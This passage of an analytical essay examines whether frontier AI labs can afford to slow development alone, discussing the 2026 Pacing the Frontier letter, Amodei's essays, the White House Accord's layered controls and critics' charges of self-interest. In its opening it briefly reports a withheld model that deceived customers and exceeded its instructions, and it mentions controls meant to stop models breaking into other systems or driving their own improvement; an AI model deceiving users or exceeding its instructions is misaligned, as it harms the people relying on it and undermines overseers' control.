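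OpenAI may also have protected its own business by waiting, because customers soon notice a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The decision shows that a leading lab can afford to withhold a faulty product, but it is weaker evidence that a lab can afford precautions whose benefits customers cannot see.

### Calls for a common pace

Most of the other steps in 2026 were calls for joint restraint and did not slow anyone down. In July, lab employees published the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. Its central request, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

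The endorsements required almost nothing of the companies, because the letter did not commit them to use such tools. The endorsements are still useful evidence of what the companies want, or at least what they want people to think they want. A lab that expected to win the race and saw little danger would have had less reason to support a way of slowing everyone down.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had tried to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. His plan for slowing the whole industry had three steps. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that Anthropic committed only to the first, letting outside evaluators work inside the company; the other two were requests to everyone else.

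Inviting evaluators takes staff time and risks leaking secrets, but it does not directly slow research. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the essay, but its proposal was for labs to slow down together. A lab could sincerely support that while still racing until the others agreed.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei moved further towards legal rules. Mowshowitz lists the essay's five principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the frontier. The speed limit would make labs wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A lab that did this alone would fall up to three months behind with each such model, but a common rule would delay all labs equally.

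Between the two essays, on September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The Chinese newspaper Beijing News describes the accord's four layers of control in *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026). Each company should have internal controls to stop its models from breaking into other systems, a team to run those controls and fix problems, an independent outside assessor, and a board committee to oversee the work. The companies will also meet regularly to develop standards.

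The Accord sets no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people oversee it. He also said the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

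Each company will have to pay for auditors and staff, but none has to slow down. The signatures are also poor evidence that one lab's restraint influences another's. All six companies signed on the same day at a meeting the president hosted to address public fears about AI, so political pressure alone could explain their agreement.

The Accord could still make later restraint easier. Labs can match each other's behaviour only if they can see it, and outside assessors and regular meetings could help a lab learn sooner that a rival had slowed down or sped up. The assessors would have to report on each lab's pace of research as well as its security.

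### Whether "we cannot slow alone" is self-serving

Critics have an obvious reason to distrust a leading company that asks everyone to slow down, because a limit on everyone's speed would make the leader harder to overtake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published his September essay, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The claim that no company can slow down alone also gives each of them an excuse to carry on until a law is passed.

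The claim can also be convenient for followers, however. According to Semafor, the head of Google DeepMind expressed a similar view early in 2026, and by September Google was well behind on released models. Followers and leaders can both prefer a common rule, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do at intermediate levels of risk. All the established labs might also benefit if regulation kept new competitors out, so their agreement does not rule out self-interest.

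The models most clearly support the claim that a lab cannot alone afford a long or severe slowdown, which can reduce its value by a fifth or more in Gan's model. They give much less support to the claim that it cannot afford small steps, such as cutting capability research by a tenth, which reduce its value very little.

Anthropic also argues that a lone pause could leave the world less safe, but that would happen only under special conditions. Total risk falls when one lab holds back in Gan's three-lab model, though badly timed restraint can raise it in the model of two countries. These models leave out a lab's influence over laws and other companies' safety practices, and losing that influence could also raise risk. Such a loss is plausible because Anthropic influenced its rivals' policies in 2023, but nobody has measured how much of that influence depends on being at the frontier.

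It is fairer to judge the labs' sincerity by whether they take steps that are within their means and do not depend on anyone else. Their record is mixed. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections before it knew whether its rivals would do the same, and OpenAI withheld a model during a close race. But Anthropic gave safety work only a small share of its research compute, and it redacted key evidence from METR's assessment. Competition is a better explanation for the redactions than for the small share of compute.

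If a lab temporarily cut its research early in the race, it would lose little and could find out how rivals respond, provided it announced the cut in advance and let evaluators confirm it. The 2026 pauses were too short and too closely tied to accidents to provide that evidence.
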